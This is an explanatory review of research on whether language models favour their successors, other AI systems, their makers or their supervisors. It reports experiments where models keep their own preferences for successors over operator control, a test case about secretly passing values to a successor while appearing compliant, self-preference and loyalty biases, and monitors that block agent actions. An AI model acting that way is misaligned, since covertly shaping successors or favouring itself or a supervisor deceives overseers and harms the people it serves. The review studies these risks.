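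A second question gave a different impression of the unmodified models. Its options covered only whether the successor would keep the old model's preferences and whether it would learn to identify with them, not whether it would follow the operator. The unmodified models chose to keep their own preferences in 98% of responses. They seem to resemble someone who leaves everything to her children by default but would put her mother first if asked to choose. The comparison is loose because a model's preferences may include helping people, in which case passing them on could be good for us.

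When the variants could give one account of what they were extra weight in a successor's training, they also favored their own, choosing it in between 67% and 88% of responses. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned that it is its goal simply generalizes that to all models. Hao and Ho tested this explanation by offering to train a successor to identify with something other than what the old model identified with. The variants trained on family, goal and preferences chose that option only 2% or 3% of the time, which suggests that they were not just passing on a belief about what models are.

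In other scenarios, the trained variants were less willing than the unmodified models to let an unrelated system replace them.

All of these were multiple-choice answers to imaginary cases. No model had tools or controlled a real successor. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that most of the models tested said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to rely on one of the two. A model that says it would hand its successor to the operator might likewise act differently if it were building one.

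Models may also repeat stories from their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar test question, in which a model can secretly give its successor its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification. An AI model based the question on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI getting out of control. A model trained on such texts might choose the sinister option because the AI in them does.

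Finally, the operator's interests can differ from humanity's. A successor that obeys its operator could be used to harm everyone else, so one that continues a model devoted to human welfare could be better for us. Hao and Ho tested who controls the successor. They didn't test whether a model would help a person in need if that left the successor worse off.

### Favouring text written by models

In other experiments, models choose between human and AI work. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five language models wrote a new description of each item. The same models then compared the two descriptions and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models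 tend to choose whichever comes first.

They also asked 13 human research assistants, six for each type of item, to choose without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Description written by | Item | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Product | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Paper | 61% | 78% |
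| GPT-4 | Film | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Product | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Film | 57% | 56% |

The models may have preferred AI-written descriptions because they were better, and the human comparison helps test this. People also preferred GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so quality may explain part of the models' preference there. Quality is a less likely explanation for products, where people mostly chose the human description. But the human results come from only six assistants, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary.

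They warn that such a bias could disadvantage people who can't or won't pay for AI help with their writing, and might eventually push people out of markets where AI systems trade with each other. These harms could occur without any loyalty between models. The models compared descriptions of the same item without being told who had written them, so they may have preferred a style of writing rather than favored other AI systems.

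If models favored their own kind in a narrower sense, each would be especially likely to choose its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with the same data. GPT-4's descriptions were popular with every model, and some models chose AI text more often than others did, so the paper adjusted for both effects. Models then chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which could easily be chance. The data would very probably have revealed a preference of five points or more.

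The data also include a predecessor and its successor, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If either model had a special preference for the other's writing, the two should have chosen each other's text more often than the general pattern predicts, but they chose it about 2 points less often. One pair is too little evidence to rule out such a preference, but the result doesn't support one.

Other studies do find some favouritism within model families. Żatuchin lists several in which models gave related models' work a boost of about 3 to 12 points. He also cites a study of 20 models judging answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. One explanation is familiarity, because models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and related models probably write alike. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems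 describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He discloses this, and his calculations use public data.)

The results differ when models know which option is connected with them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured job candidates or technologies associated with the model they took themselves to be. Even when instructed to be neutral and unbiased, they favoured that option 64.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This looks more like partiality than a preference for a certain style of prose does. But it depended on which model they believed they were at the time, so a system might favour an unrelated model it had mistaken for its successor and ignore the real one.

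### Favouring makers and supervisors

Some models also favour the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models respond to bad news about their own developer and about other companies, and finds that some play down their developer's controversies. It scores them from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is always favourable to its own company and always unfavourable to the others. Developers might have trained this bias into their models deliberately, or it might have arisen by accident. Making excuses for a company is very different from looking after its employees or people in general.

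*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models that advised an organisation while reporting to one person in it. Without being told to, the models tended to favour that person's private interests in their recommendations, even when this harmed the organisation. The effect was stronger when the model reported to the chief executive than to the board or an outside auditor.

This is some evidence that today's models can put particular people first, and that whom they favour depends on position in an organisation. This would be more reassuring if AI systems always reported to people who had everyone's interests at heart. If companies begin to use AI systems as managers, a model that favours its supervisor might favour another AI. An experiment could test this by changing only whether the supervisor is a person or a model.

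### Traits that pass from model to model by accident

A successor can also come to resemble an older model without either system acting to bring this about. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. The researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it generate unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, and even used cat puns in its answers.

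Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Alibaba model. Another team found it in a small Google model. The effect doesn't happen every time.

The 2026 paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. This explanation is hard to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it adjusts models for its customers. If the explanation is right, a successor trained from scratch may be in little danger of picking up traits this way, but a company that uses LoRA to make many variants of one model would have more reason to worry. Hao and Ho also used LoRA and don't know whether their results would hold with other training methods.

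If the effect is real outside these experiments, a successor could inherit a trait even if every mention of it were removed from the training data. This could help or harm people, because concern for human welfare might pass on as easily as indifference to it. The effect could also slow the drift of goals over many generations. But a model can pass on traits to a successor without favouring it or giving it resources.

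### What developers ask of models that build models

Some of the rules developers have written for their models' behavior apply to work on successors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, including honesty and care for the world. Anthropic's summary of the document lists being "broadly safe" first, meaning that Claude does not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development.

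A Claude model that secretly passed its own goals to its successor would break this rule, because the people overseeing the successor would be mistaken about what they had built. The rule protects "appropriate" oversight, so someone has to decide what is appropriate, and the words "current phase" suggest that Anthropic may relax it later. The rule is about who stays in control, so it wouldn't help a model decide how to divide its computing power between a successor and a sick person if its overseers had no view.

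Older models have already had some influence on the rules for newer ones. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models as contributors, although people wrote and approved the document. This kind of inheritance is more open than subliminal learning because anyone can read the document.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. As Hao and Ho summarise it, the assistant must not pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown, or accumulate computing power and other resources as ends in themselves. Whether the ban on self-preservation covers a model that shapes its successor depends on whether the successor counts as part of the "self". Hao and Ho complain that neither company settles what a model's "I" refers to. Their experiment suggests that this matters in practice, since changing what "I" referred to changed what models chose for their successors.

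A written rule is evidence of what a developer wants from its models, just as a filial code is evidence of what a community wants from its sons, but we have to look at what models do to learn whether they comply. Anthropic's September figures, reported by Raj, give a little information about this. In August, the company had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it went ahead. The monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

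These numbers are a poor guide to how Claude treats its successors. An agent's action may be blocked for many reasons, most of which probably have nothing to do with favouring another model. The counts also include only what the monitors catch, and a slight bias in the choice of training examples would be much harder to catch than an attempt to delete a file. The unmodified models in Hao and Ho's experiment behaved as developers would hope, but none of them was a Claude model, so their answers can't show whether Claude follows Anthropic's rule.
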